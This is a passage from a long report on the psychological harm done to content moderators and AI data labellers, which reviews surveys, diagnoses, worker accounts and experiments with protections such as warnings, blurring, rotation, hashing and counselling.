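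An outsourcing firm that raises pay may lose clients to cheaper competitors. Sama said it already paid nearly double what other moderation firms in East Africa did, so a client that cared only about price had cheaper options. The same pressure exists in richer countries. Kirn Gill II, who rates Google search results for Telus in Missouri at $14 an hour, expected to lose the job when the state's minimum wage rose to $15. A single outsourcing firm therefore has good reason to worry about raising its prices, but a client such as OpenAI has less of an excuse, because it could write a minimum wage for labellers into its contracts with every supplier.

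Vota (2026), who once supported using digital jobs to reduce poverty, accepts in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits* that the trial is the best evidence that some workers moved up, but criticises it for what it did not test. People in the trial left Sama one at a time, while a big client contract had the company hiring. Nobody has measured what happens when 1,108 people with the same skills look for work in Nairobi in the same month. Sama's data on former employees can't answer this either, because only 32% of those sampled in a 2016 audit had completed the company's follow-up survey.

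## What repeated exposure does to workers' health

The Nairobi trial followed people's earnings and employment. Most of the evidence on whether moderating violent and sexual material makes people ill comes instead from studies of social media moderators. Workers describe similar problems across these studies, and psychologists can explain most of these problems, but it is far less certain how many workers develop them.

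### How watching or reading can injure

Secondary trauma means trauma symptoms that come from seeing or reading about harm done to other people. One explanation is that people learn fear by watching others as well as from their own experience. In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who sees a serious crash at a badly designed nearby junction on television and sensibly avoids it afterwards. A moderator who watches assaults for hours may learn fear in the same way, but the events pose no danger to them and give them nothing in particular to avoid. Fear learned by watching is less likely to become a lasting illness than fear after a direct attack, though researchers have linked it to depression and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in jobs such as journalism.

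Intrusive images are involuntary memories of the material. Gauthier and colleagues surveyed 166 moderators, mostly in Asia and Latin America, who had an average of 13 such memories in two weeks. Harmless situations can trigger them. In *Understanding and supporting law enforcement professionals working with distressing material*, a small interview study, seven people described flashbacks, some of which came when they were with children they knew or during intimate moments with a partner. Two others reported no effect. Another was absorbed in the work and noticed the effects only after it stopped. A survey of current staff would miss such delayed effects.

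Moderators also get used to what they see. This helps them watch a stabbing and move on to the next item, but the numbness can continue outside work. *When Testing AI Tests Us*, which compares AI red-teamers with moderators, describes the main safeguard as keeping an emotional distance from the material on shift while trying to preserve normal reactions to distressing events in everyday life.

Long exposure can also change what people believe about themselves and others, a change psychologists call vicarious trauma. *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, an online survey of moderators, measured it partly by asking whether they agreed that most people are not trustworthy. Someone who reviews reports of child abuse for a year encounters more abusers than most people do in a lifetime, and could easily come to overestimate how common they are.

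### What speed, isolation and secrecy add

In interviews for Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), moderators in Colombia and Kenya said they had 7 to 12 seconds for each case and reviewed 700 to 1,000 cases a shift. These figures don't account for a full shift, since 1,000 cases at 12 seconds each take only 3 hours and 20 minutes. Some cases may have taken much longer, or different people may have given the two figures. At 7 to 12 seconds a case, a moderator who needs two minutes to recover from a video falls 10 to 17 cases behind.

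Workers who miss their targets can lose their bonuses, which made up as much as 70% of some workers' pay. One man in Ghana told Equidem that his was 72% of his income. A moderator in Colombia, quoted in UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens*, said that managers demanded more speed and then "punish us for not meeting the quality standard", which changed every month. *Engineered precarities* (2026), from the German development agency GIZ, reports complaints about live video monitoring and low tolerance for mistakes.

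The same pressure discourages breaks. According to Equidem, some supervisors threatened workers who took more than an hour and a half of well-being breaks a week (18 minutes a day). In the online survey, moderators who felt bad about taking breaks were more distressed. Moderators who had supportive colleagues, or who received feedback about how their work helped users, were less distressed.

When the researchers took these working conditions into account, the link between frequent exposure and distress was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that a good workplace can protect people from the effects of the material. That is plausible, but everyone answered the questions only once, so distress could also be what makes people withdraw from colleagues and feel guilty about breaks.

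Secrecy makes it harder to get support from anyone else. In the international sample, moderators who had talked about their job with fewer people had worse PTSD and depression scores. Gauthier and colleagues did not find this in their smaller US sample. NDAs discourage such conversations, and Sama's covered anything related to the company's operations. Equidem says that NDAs also keep some workers from seeking care. Even counselling at work may not feel private. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) found that 31% of moderators at one company had at least some worries about the confidentiality of its well-being service, and that these moderators were more distressed than the rest.

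### Screening for PTSD and diagnosing it

The standard American psychiatric manual, DSM-5, defines PTSD as a reaction to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. The symptoms fall into four groups: intrusive memories, avoidance of reminders, negative changes in thinking and mood, and being constantly on edge. A diagnosis requires symptoms from all four groups, lasting more than a month and causing distress or problems in daily life. The manual normally excludes events seen only on a screen but makes an exception for repeated or extreme exposure at work, so a moderator who watches killings every day can qualify.

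Screening for PTSD is a quick check by questionnaire. In the questionnaire Gauthier and colleagues used, people rate 20 symptoms from 0 to 4, and a total of 27.5 or more out of 80 suggests PTSD. Diagnosis requires an interview, in which a trained clinician asks what happened, which symptoms followed and how severe they are.

Questionnaires and interviews can give very different results, especially when few people have the illness. Suppose 5 of 100 workers have PTSD, and a questionnaire flags 4 of them along with 15% of the healthy workers. It would flag about 18 people, of whom 14 would not have PTSD. Something like this may have happened in the US part of Gauthier and colleagues' study, where 5 of 19 moderators scored above the cut-off but only 1 met the criteria in an interview. With so few people, the interview result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 26%.

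### What the surveys of social media moderators found

| Study | Who took part | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* | 188 people who answered an open online survey | 35% had moderate to severe distress |
| Spence and DeMarco | 160 of about 200 moderators at one company | 24% had moderate to severe distress |
| Gauthier and colleagues, international | 166 moderators in several countries | 26% above the PTSD cut-off, 48% above the depression cut-off |
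| Gauthier and colleagues, US | 19 moderators | 26% above the PTSD cut-off, 42% above the depression cut-off |
| Gauthier and colleagues, US comparison group | 26 tech-support workers and data labellers | 15% above the PTSD cut-off, 31% above the depression cut-off |

The first two studies come from the same research group and used the same ten questions about distress in the past week, with a total score from 0 to 40. For the earlier study, the researchers advertised on social media and asked moderators to pass the survey on. Nobody knows how many people saw the survey and ignored it, and moderators whom the job had hurt had more reason to answer.

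Spence and DeMarco surveyed one company that moderates for the entertainment industry, and 80% of its moderators replied. Of those who replied, 39 people (24%) had moderate to severe distress. The share among all the company's moderators would be about 20% if the 40 or so who did not reply were all well, and about 40% if they were all distressed. The average distress score was 10.7, compared with 4.7 in an earlier study of the general population. In a study of students, 17% scored in the moderate-to-severe range.

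These moderators probably had an easier job than many. Only 29% saw distressing material every day, although 34% had seen child sexual abuse material at some point. Those who saw distressing material daily scored about 4.5 points higher on distress than those who saw it weekly or monthly, and also had more secondary trauma. But half of the 89 people who had moved from customer support said their well-being had improved. Spence and DeMarco suggest that the company's tailored support for moderators may explain this, but the reason may instead be that answering angry customers all day was worse.

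Of these researchers, only Gauthier and colleagues both interviewed moderators for diagnosis and compared them with other workers. They emphasise that moderators were eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, but that figure is based on three moderators and nobody in the comparison group, and the difference was gone three months later. They also report a very large difference in interviewer-rated PTSD severity. But interviewers rated PTSD symptoms only for people with a qualifying trauma, which included all 19 moderators and just one of the 26 others. The other 25 were therefore counted as zero, whatever their symptoms. On the questionnaire, which everyone filled in, moderators averaged 16 and the others 10, a difference that could be due to chance.

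Some of the other differences are more convincing. Physical complaints such as headaches and stomach problems were moderate to severe in 89% of moderators and 50% of the comparison group. More moderators had been depressed at some time in their lives (58% compared with 27%), but nobody examined them before they took the job, so some of the depression may have started before then. More of the comparison group drank at hazardous levels (38% compared with 11% of moderators).

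In the international sample, 43 participants (26%) had probable PTSD. The paper at one point gives the proportion as about half, but that counts only the 90 participants who reported a qualifying trauma.

How many hours a day people spent on distressing material did not predict their symptoms in either sample. This is weak evidence that hours don't matter, because few people spent more than about four. Frequent negative thoughts, such as "I'm a loser", were the strongest predictor of both PTSD and depression scores, even three months later. But such thoughts are a common symptom of depression, so the questionnaires partly measured the same thing. Microsoft paid for the research but had no role in its design or analysis.

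All of these studies measured people who were already moderators. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 moderators at the outsourcing firm TaskUs from their first three months in the job. Their average score for secondary traumatic stress was 21.1 at the start and 21.2 after 11 to 16 months, on a scale from 10 to 50 where 22 or less is low. Burnout rose slightly. Savio and colleagues conclude that moderators who took part in the company's resilience programme were not at significant risk of growing distress during the study.

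There are several reasons for caution. The researchers work for TaskUs, there was no comparison group, and the company screens applicants for psychological traits before hiring them. Only 131 of the 311 people stayed in the study to the end. The figures for the two groups imply that the 180 who dropped out had an average starting score of about 21.8, compared with 20.2 for those who stayed. The gap is small, but it is in the direction one would expect if struggling people tended to leave. People were first measured up to three months after they started, so the study would have missed any harm done in the first weeks.

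### Diagnoses in Kenya and workers' own accounts

In December 2024 the Guardian reported that Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, Kenya, had diagnosed PTSD in more than 140 former Facebook moderators who had worked at Sama. Of the 144 people he assessed, 81% had severe or extremely severe symptoms, in most cases at least a year after leaving the job.

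A doctor's diagnosis is better evidence than a questionnaire, but all 144 moderators assessed were among 185 people suing Meta and Sama. They had volunteered for the assessment, which became evidence in the case. People who are ill have more reason to join such a lawsuit, and claimants have a financial interest in the result, as the companies have in disputing it. If the diagnoses are right, at least 140 people became seriously ill, but the diagnoses don't show what share of Sama's moderators did. For example, if 600 people had done the job over the years, 140 would be 23% of them, which would still be a very high rate for a desk job.

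Interviews describe people's suffering in more detail but don't show how common it is. Equidem interviewed 113 workers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines between August and October 2024. Accounts of the research give different sample sizes because Equidem engaged with 116 workers. Some summaries also leave out Ghana, although they quote the worker there whose bonus was 72% of his income. The interviewees included 42 people at firms working for Meta, 24 at firms working for ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and 17 at firms working for OpenAI.

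Workers described insomnia, hair loss, anxiety, depression and suicidal thoughts to Equidem. One person had lost 15 kilos in six to eight months. Exposure to violent sexual material left some with sexual trauma and a sense of detachment. Equidem used pseudonyms to protect the workers from retaliation, so outsiders cannot check individual cases. It did not compare them with other low-paid workers on short contracts, who may also sleep badly.

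Clinicians have also described individual cases. In *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation*, Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues (2024) report on a moderator with PTSD whom they saw at a hospital in Barcelona. In *A Mental Health Intervention for Data Workers*, Malgwi (2025) writes as a clinical psychologist and former patient who developed PTSD after moderating violent material for Meta at Sama.

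GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), written by the Aapti Institute, reports anxiety, depression, insomnia and symptoms consistent with PTSD among workers in Africa and Asia, and says that very few get suitable support. It is based on earlier research and consultations with organisers, researchers and journalists. It and Equidem may have relied on some of the same studies and the same network of campaigners, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

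### People who label for generative AI

None of the surveys in the table covered people who label harmful material for generative models. Gauthier and colleagues' comparison group included data labellers, but only those who did not expect to see anything distressing. *AURA* (2024) notes that researchers have had to draw on studies of journalists, emergency dispatchers and detectives to predict how the work might affect people who label and test AI. According to *Locating Risk* (2025), the effects of exposure on these workers have received less attention than their pay.

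The evidence is a handful of accounts. The four people Perrigo interviewed about Sama's work for OpenAI all said the work had scarred them, and Equidem spoke to 17 people in OpenAI's supply chain. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025) reports that OpenAI investigated Equidem's claims and found no evidence to support them. Briefly's *In the end, you feel blank*, an excerpt from Anuj Behal's February 2026 Guardian article about women in India, describes Monsumi Murmu, who labels up to 800 videos and images on an average day. Over eight hours, that would be one every 36 seconds. She works on the veranda of her family's home, one of the few places with a mobile signal, and can hear the household as she watches a video of a group of men pinning down a woman.

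Murmu's labels train software to recognise violence and abuse, which could protect users of a social network or a chatbot. For someone in her position, it hardly matters which, because similar material can reasonably be expected to cause similar injuries. Sama did work for both social networks and chatbots in the same city. Some AI labellers could see a lot of harmful text, because active learning fills their queues with it. People who rate ordinary chatbot answers see far less.

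Red-teaming is harder to compare with moderation, because red-teamers write harmful requests as well as read the results. Writing abuse might cause guilt or shame that moderators don't feel, or controlling what comes next might make the work easier to bear. Gauthier and colleagues say only that similar risks "could emerge" in red-teaming, and they cannot test this with their data.

### Text, pictures and machine-made material

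Most of the moderators in these studies handled a mixture of text, images and video, and the researchers did not report separate results for each. Video is probably worse on average because it adds movement and sound, but text can also cause harm. The Sama labeller with recurring visions had only read the passage that caused them. Readers have to picture the scene themselves, and some do so more vividly than others. In Gauthier and colleagues' international sample, people who used more mental imagery in daily life had somewhat worse PTSD scores, at least among those who reported a qualifying trauma. The smaller US sample did not confirm this.

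It is also unclear whether knowing that a machine made the material helps, because none of the studies here compared people's reactions to the same image when they believed it was real and when they believed it was generated. There are reasons to expect some benefit. *No Evidence of Protection* (McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues, 2026) describes a theory that people react less strongly to things that feel distant, and that events feel more distant the less likely they are to have happened. It cites a review of 100 studies in which various kinds of psychological distance reduced emotional reactions by about half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect. But the paper's own experiment, which used 32 real images, found that imagining bulletproof glass in front of the screen did not help, so techniques meant to create distance do not always work.

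There are also reasons to expect that knowing a picture is AI-generated does little to protect workers. Knowing that a film is fiction does not stop people from having nightmares about it. A former xAI worker said some of Grok's abuse material made them sick, even though part of it was AI-generated. Labellers often can't tell whether a picture is real, and a generated picture may show a real child's face. Researchers could test the effect fairly simply by giving two groups the same pictures in a simulated moderation task like McDonough and colleagues', telling one group that a computer had made them, and counting the intrusive memories afterwards.

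DSM-5's criteria for PTSD refer to the details of "traumatic event(s)", and it is unclear whether a scene that never took place counts as one. If clinicians decided that it didn't, a worker could have every symptom of PTSD from generated images and still not qualify for the diagnosis.

### Does almost everyone get hurt?

Harm was less widespread in the surveys than Perrigo's interviews and the Kenyan diagnoses might suggest. In the one-company study, about three-quarters of the moderators had less than moderate distress, as did at least 16 of the 46 who saw distressing material every day. Even in the open survey, which probably attracted people with complaints, almost two-thirds scored below the moderate range, though only 7% were in the healthy range.

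Companies rarely back their reassurances with data. Meta told Equidem that it takes support for reviewers seriously and requires contractors to provide round-the-clock on-site support with trained practitioners, but this doesn't show how many contractors comply. OSHwiki, run by the EU's workplace safety agency, notes that many labellers report getting no psychological support. OpenAI's finding of no evidence depends on whom it asked and whether they felt free to answer. Sama's assurances about counselling raise the same problem, because its NDAs stop former workers from describing their conditions in public.

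Open surveys, lawsuits and interviews arranged through campaigners probably make harm look more common than it is, while surveys that managers hand out, NDAs and the departure of people who can't cope probably make it look rarer. Surveys of current staff also miss symptoms that begin after the job ends. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) adds that researchers don't agree on what to measure, which makes it hard to combine their results.

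The surveys best support an estimate that roughly a quarter to a third of social media moderators have substantial distress, compared with 17% in the study of students. Estimates of PTSD range from 5% of a small US group, assessed by interview, to nearly all of the 144 Kenyan claimants whom Kanyanya assessed, with a questionnaire estimate of 26% in between. These groups also worked in very different conditions. More than half of the US moderators earned at least $90,000 a year, while Sama paid moderators in Kenya about 60,000 shillings a month, less than $6,000 a year.

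A better study would assess people before their first shift, include a comparison group from the same city with similar pay, and keep in touch with those who leave. Outsourcing firms are well placed to help. TaskUs, for example, already tests applicants before hiring them and surveys its staff every six months, but it could not say whether the 180 people missing from the last round had quit or had not replied.

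## Ways to protect people who still have to look

Employers can make disturbing work easier to bear in many ways, such as putting warnings on task pages or providing on-site therapists. Researchers have tested few of these measures properly. Nearly all the controlled experiments concern how the material looks on screen, probably because volunteers can try out a blurred picture in half an hour. Testing counselling or shorter hours would require an employer's cooperation for months.

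### Warnings before a task

A warning helps by letting people decide not to look at a disturbing picture, or not to look that day. But Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025) note in *Worker Discretion Advised* that some content warnings on social media may raise people's anxiety beforehand, especially if they have a history of trauma. A warning without a real choice might therefore leave a worker worse off.

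On gig platforms, the person who writes the task usually decides whether to include a warning. *Locating Risk* calls these people task designers and reports interviews with 23 of them, 16 from industry and 7 from universities. Most had designed tasks that involved hate speech, and nine had used violent or graphic material. Their warnings followed no common standard. Some named the type of content and the feelings it might cause, such as fear. Others mentioned only "sensitive or controversial material", or put words like "toxicity" in the keyword field and left workers to guess. One thought an accurate task description was a sufficient warning.

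Some designers held back from warning workers because they thought it would change the answers. A person who knows that a task is about bias in job adverts may look harder for bias and find more of it. Others worried that warnings and screening would put workers off and delay the project. One assumed that people who used the internet regularly would not be shocked.

The worry that warnings bias answers makes sense in an opinion study, where researchers want people's first reactions. It is much weaker for safety labelling, because labellers have to read the taxonomy anyway and so already know to look for categories such as sexual content involving minors. Leaving out a warning can also make the data worse. One designer noticed more short, vague answers when workers had not been properly warned, though this was an impression and not a controlled comparison.

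Designers who gave no warning rarely faced consequences. One said their company had rules on informing workers but took no action against people who ignored them. Ethics boards had exempted all of the university researchers' projects from the stricter rules for research on people. Some designers learned about the harm only from complaints, including one whose worker wrote that the task had given him PTSD. Another had stopped asking for feedback because they believed workers exaggerated. On one platform, workers who left a task early never saw the feedback form, so the designer heard only from those who finished.

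Qian and colleagues then asked 15 task designers, 11 workers and 3 platform representatives how to improve warnings. The researchers met each person separately because workers might not speak freely in front of people who could refuse them work. They sometimes showed one group's anonymised answers to another. Participants first described their ideal system, then criticised and changed the researchers' sketches. The sketches for workers ranged from no choice to filters that would hide, for example, every task about cyberbullying. The sketches for designers included an AI tool that would suggest a warning for them to accept.

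Workers wanted clear, specific warnings and enough information to choose. Designers feared that too much detail would drive people away, and the platforms wanted to protect workers without interfering much or slowing recruitment. Based on these sessions, Qian and colleagues recommend filters that adapt to the worker and AI help with writing warnings. Nobody has yet shown that either reduces distress, but the filters look more promising because a worker sets a filter once for every task, while an AI-written warning still depends on a designer who wants to use it.

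Some platforms already have simpler tools. Prolific, a site where researchers recruit paid participants, asks study designers whether their work contains disturbing content. Workers can opt in to sensitive tasks, and designers can choose to recruit only those who have. One designer in *Locating Risk* chose not to use the filter because the study needed people who were sensitive to the material.

### Refusing without losing pay

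One designer told workers that they could quit at any time without harm to their record, but anyone who quit midway received no money. Suppose a task pays $5 for labelling 50 images, and the 41st shows a corpse. A worker who stops there gets nothing for $4 of work, but would get the full $5 for labelling ten more images. The designer could remove this pressure to continue by paying for each finished image. Another designer asked for consent at the start and let people decline without penalty, which is fairer, though they had to decide before seeing anything.

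Employees can have the same problem. Agents on Sama's project for OpenAI lost their explicit-content bonus when they moved to other work, and a Telus worker feared that opting out would leave no tasks at all. A right to refuse does little to help workers unless the employer has other work at the same pay. The right can be limited to certain topics. The Victorian Government's *Support for staff*, guidance for public servants in Australia who moderate social media, recommends letting them opt out of those they expect to find disturbing. A new parent could avoid child abuse material and still label fraud.

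Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Complex Ethical Challenges of Data Annotation* (2024) describes WellLabeled, a project in which four Stanford students looked into how people who label toxic material are treated. They met staff at Scale AI and members of Turkopticon, an organisation run by workers on Amazon's gig platform Mechanical Turk. Turkopticon told them about a worker who had to classify images of suicide without warning, guidance or a chance to consent. Zach Robertson, who started the project, pointed out that such tasks may be the best-paid ones available, so people who live on this income often don't feel free to choose others. Robertson also earned $100 an hour writing difficult logic questions for OpenAI, so the graphic work is far from the best-paid in the industry.

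The students proposed that companies tell workers what an assignment involves, let them move to less toxic projects, and offer help to those who suffer. They also suggested blurring graphic images automatically and using more red-teaming, which may give workers more control than moderation does. But red-teaming may not be better for workers, because they have to think up the harmful content themselves. Researchers have tested blurring several times.

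### Blurred and grey images

Blurring hides wounds and faces, and greyscale turns blood grey. In 2019, Facebook gave its moderators both settings and let them mute videos. Muting should keep them from hearing screams, but they can't use it when the offence is in what someone says. None of the experiments below tested muting.

*Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, a 2019 paper by Google researchers Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, reports a trial of greyscale and blurred images with people who reviewed real material for the company. The reviewers worked normally for two weeks. For the next two, 76 of them saw images in greyscale but could switch back to colour, and 37 saw blurred images but could hover the mouse over one to see the original. Greyscale improved reviewers' positive mood, while blurring made it worse and frustrated them. Neither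 change reduced negative feelings. The reviewers all knew that their images had changed, so some of the benefit of greyscale may have come from expecting it to help.

Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, tested whether finer control over the blur would help. They had Mechanical Turk workers label images as sexual, graphic or safe. Some saw the originals and some saw a fixed blur. Others could remove the blur with a slider, click on a small area to reveal it permanently, or hover the mouse over an area to reveal it briefly.

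| Version | Accuracy compared with no blur | Share who said the work would leave them emotionally drained |
|---|---|---|
| No blur | | 40% |
| Medium blur, fixed | 11.5 points lower | 30% |
| Strong blur, fixed | 26.9 points lower | 19% |
| Strong blur with slider | 4.5 points lower | 36% |
| Strong blur, click to reveal | 1.6 points lower | 51% |
| Strong blur, hover to reveal | 0.4 points higher | 18% |

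A strong fixed blur made the work less draining but caused many more mistakes. Hovering to reveal parts of the image gave the same relief with no loss of accuracy, and it took no longer. Clicking to reveal them was the most exhausting, perhaps because it took so many clicks to see enough of the picture. Das and colleagues recommend the hover version. But each person judged only nine images, each version had only about 30 to 40 people, and people rated their exhaustion by imagining this were their job. Their ratings of comfort and negative feelings did not differ significantly between versions.

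Later evidence is less encouraging. In two online experiments modelled on Facebook's settings and published in 2026, psychologists in Australia used 32 images, most of them disturbing. In one, they randomly assigned 309 people to see the images in their original form, in greyscale or with a fixed blur. Participants then read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came back to them. Neither greyscale nor blurring made a significant difference to mood, anxiety or the number of intrusive memories. The blurred group had the most intrusive memories, though that could be due to chance. People in this group said they had put a lot of effort into imagining the missing details, which might explain why the blur did not help.

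In the other experiment, 365 people chose a format, as Facebook's moderators can. Seventy percent kept the originals, about half of them to judge accurately. Those who chose blur or greyscale felt no better afterwards and found their intrusive memories more distressing. Sensitive people were probably more likely to choose those settings, so this doesn't show that the settings did harm. Accuracy on the clearest violations was almost identical in every format, so people who kept the originals for accuracy gained little.

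No one in the Australian experiments used the hover version, so these results do not contradict it. A person who hovers can look at the corner of a picture, see a weapon and decide without seeing the victim's face. A fixed blur shows the whole scene unclearly and leaves the viewer to imagine the details.

### Cartoons, paintings and softened words

More recent experiments have used software that redraws or rewrites the material. In *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023), a painting style reduced viewers' negative feelings by 38% on average, a drawing style by 30% and a partial blur by 26%. In one test of the painting style, 87 of 107 people could still say what the picture showed, but some found the vagueness disturbing.

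*Exploring Intervention Techniques to Alleviate Negative Emotions during Video Content Moderation Tasks* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested six measures on 280 Mechanical Turk workers who labelled videos of car crashes. Negative emotions rose significantly among people who saw blurred or grey videos, or who got messages about the value of their work, but not among those who saw videos with a cartoon filter or pleasant clips between the crashes. Lee and colleagues conclude that the filter and the clips work, but a significant rise in one group and a smaller, non-significant rise in another may differ only by chance. In interviews, people said that the cartoon filter made them less accurate and the clips made them slower.

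Text is harder to soften because the harm is in the meaning. In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 80 people in South Korea 100 news comments each, half of them hateful, and asked which to delete. One group saw the original comments with the targets and insults highlighted. For a second group, the software hid who the target was. A third saw milder wording by a language model, and a fourth got both changes but could click to see the original.

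| Version | Mood before and after, from −24 to +24 | Accuracy | Hateful comments caught | Minutes for 100 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12.0, then 2.0 | 79% | 62% | 18 |
| Target hidden | 10.7, then 2.7 | 75% | 54% | 18 |
| Milder wording | 10.4, then 0.2 | 80% | 67% | 26 |
| Both, with originals on request | 10.4, then −0.3 | 79% | 71% | 25 |

Mood fell sharply in every group. The groups differed clearly only in time, and the differences in mood, accuracy and hateful comments caught could all be due to chance. Yet 75% of the people who read the milder wording said that it had protected their well-being, and some said it kept them from absorbing the commenters' opinions. Employers therefore shouldn't judge a protective tool only by whether staff like it. Park and colleagues' groups of 20 were too small to detect a modest benefit, though, so their results don't show that the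 method is useless.

Softening text also causes a problem in labelling that it may not cause in moderation, because the classifier has to learn from the original words. If a model rewrites a threat as an insult, the labeller will give the original the wrong severity level, and the classifier will learn the mistake.

### Hours, breaks and rotation

Guidance on moderation commonly includes limits on exposure. The Victorian Government recommends requiring a break every two hours, and *Behind the screen*, from the EU's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA), lists limited exposure and adequate breaks among the measures that can help. Having a break may matter more than what people do during it. *Awe Versus Aww* (2022), an experiment with more than 300 experienced moderators, found that showing them cute or awe-inspiring pictures in their breaks had little effect.

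Rotation means moving people between harmful and harmless queues. In the earlier example of active learning, a labeller read about 60 harmful texts a shift. If two labellers took turns on this queue, each would average about 30 a shift, and the total would stay the same. If every harmful text does equal damage, rotation only spreads the same damage across more people. It reduces the damage if people recover between exposures, or if most of the harm comes after a person has seen a great deal of harmful text.

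In surveys, Spence and DeMarco linked more frequent exposure to more distress, while Gauthier and colleagues found no link between distress and daily hours. Neither study randomly assigned people to different amounts of exposure, so people who coped badly may already have moved to easier queues. An outsourcing firm could settle much of this by randomly choosing which teams start rotating first and comparing them with the teams still waiting.

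### Pictures that nobody has to see twice

Once a person has confirmed that an image shows child abuse, the company can store its digital fingerprint and block every later copy without anyone opening it. Some fingerprints still match after small changes to the image, such as resizing. If users upload the same image 1,000 times, only one or two people have to see it, instead of reviewers seeing it 1,000 times.

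Matching files against a list of confirmed harmful images protects workers regardless of which theory of trauma is right, because they never see the images it catches. It works less well with generative AI because someone has to look at each new image before it can be added to the list. Adding a generated image helps if people share it, but a user who asks for a hundred variations creates a hundred new files.

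Labelling projects could also reduce how many people read each harmful item. At least three people labelled each item in NVIDIA's Aegis2.0 dataset, so the worst conversations were read at least three times as often as with one labeller. A company could instead ask for second and third opinions only when the first labeller is unsure, and on a small random sample to check quality. This would catch fewer mistakes, but obvious cases, such as clear child abuse, rarely need more than one opinion.

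### Counselling and colleagues

Companies mention counselling more than any other protection, but there is little evidence on how well it works for this job. *Content moderator coping strategies*, an anonymous survey, found that moderators who used their employer's well-being services had no less distress or secondary trauma than those who didn't. Most moderators coped by turning to colleagues, and those who did had less distress and secondary trauma. For *Content Moderators’ Strategies for Coping with the Stress of Moderating Content Online*, Spence, Harrison and colleagues interviewed 11 people who had dealt with child sexual abuse material, and the interviewees also stressed support from colleagues.

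Counselling may help even if a survey shows no benefit, because the people who feel worst have the most reason to see a counsellor. Illness may also cause isolation rather than result from it. "Well-being services" can mean anything from a yoga class to trauma therapy. *Locating Risk* lists established psychotherapies for trauma, as well as playing Tetris after the work to disrupt visual flashbacks, but notes that such help rarely reaches gig workers.

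The outsourcing firm TaskUs recommends combining clinical support, technology that limits exposure, and time away from moderation. That is sensible, though the firm sells moderation services and its study of its resilience programme had no comparison group. Support from colleagues costs less than therapy, but gig workers have no colleagues to talk to, and their NDAs discourage them from talking to anyone else. A platform could open a private forum for people on the same project, who have all seen the same material and signed the same contract.

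### Extra pay

A bonus for disturbing work compensates people for the harm without reducing it. It also gives them a reason to stay, as the bonus at Sama did.

Employers can pay extra for reviewing harmful material without penalising workers who move to other work. They can continue the bonus for some months after a worker changes queues, or pay eight hours' wages for six hours spent on harmful material. The second option raises hourly pay and reduces exposure, but it increases the labour cost of each label by a third.

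### Why workers go without measures that exist

Many protections slow people down, and targets rarely allow for this. In the Korean experiment, people who read the milder wording got through about 69 comments in the time others took for 100. A moderator whose target assumes the faster speed would have to give up either the tool or the bonus. Accuracy targets also discourage the use of protections, because someone who fears losing a bonus over a mistake will want to see the original image even if the blurred one would have been enough.

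Qian and colleagues point out that gig workers seldom have a human resources department or mental health support, and have little recourse when a task harms them. The platform can blame the task designer for choosing the content, while the designer can argue that the platform is responsible for the workers.

Clients also leave the care of workers to the supplier, as OpenAI did with Sama and Google did with GlobalLogic. But the client sets the price, and a supplier that won its contract by bidding on cost per label can't easily afford a slower interface or a shorter shift. The University of Queensland (2025), summarising its research on how harsh employment conditions affect moderation, calls for platforms to disclose their spending on moderators, including outsourced ones. A client that wanted workers to use protections could write them into the contract, set output targets that allow for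 them, and pay for them.

### What the voluntary standards ask of buyers

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large AI companies, wrote voluntary guidance for developers who buy data work. It asks them to pay at least a local living wage, test a task on a small scale first, give clear instructions and keep a channel open for workers' questions. Developers can do all of this even if they never meet the workers.

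The other set comes from a global alliance of moderators' unions, which UNI Global Union supports. According to Oman Observer's *Big Tech Moderators Unite to Fight Trauma*, its eight protocols include limited exposure time, realistic quotas and counselling around the clock. These address trauma more directly than the Partnership's guidance does. Realistic quotas matter most, because without them workers may have no time for counselling. The Partnership's guidance is probably easier for a company to accept, since most of it also improves the data, while exposure limits mainly cost money.

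There is very little evidence that buyers comply with either. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, worked with the Partnership to apply its guidance and published an account in 2022, but the account is the company's own description of its practice, not an audit. Only 1% of the US data workers in the 2025 union survey had a limit on their exposure. Even if the true share were ten times as high, 90% of workers would have no limit.

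Fairwork comes closest to an independent check, though it uses its own standards and could not confirm that Sama had kept all its promises. Buyers could supply better evidence. Labelling software usually records which items each person opens, so a company could publish how many harmful items its labellers see in a typical shift. It could also publish how many labellers have asked to move to other work and kept their pay.

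## How far models can replace human labellers and reviewers

Blurring, job rotation and counselling make harmful material easier for workers to look at, while giving the work to models could spare them from seeing it. Models can write the harmful examples used to train a classifier, which would otherwise come from red-teamers or real users. They can assign the labels. They can also apply a written policy directly to a prompt or output, so a company can change a rule by editing the policy instead of labelling a new training set.

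| What the model does | Work it removes | Work it leaves to people |
|---|---|---|
| Writes harmful examples | Writing abuse, or collecting it from users | Deciding which kinds of harm to cover, and checking that the examples resemble real traffic |
| Assigns labels | Reading most of the items | Settling disputes and auditing the labels |
| Applies a written policy | Labelling a new training set after a rule change | Writing the policy and labelling a set of items to test it on |

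### Examples written by a model

To make synthetic data, someone lists the kinds of harm that a classifier has to recognise and instructs a model to generate many examples of each. People or programs then remove duplicates and failed examples. OpenAI's 2022 synthetic examples helped it start building its classifier, but they contributed far less to the finished version than labelled texts from users did.

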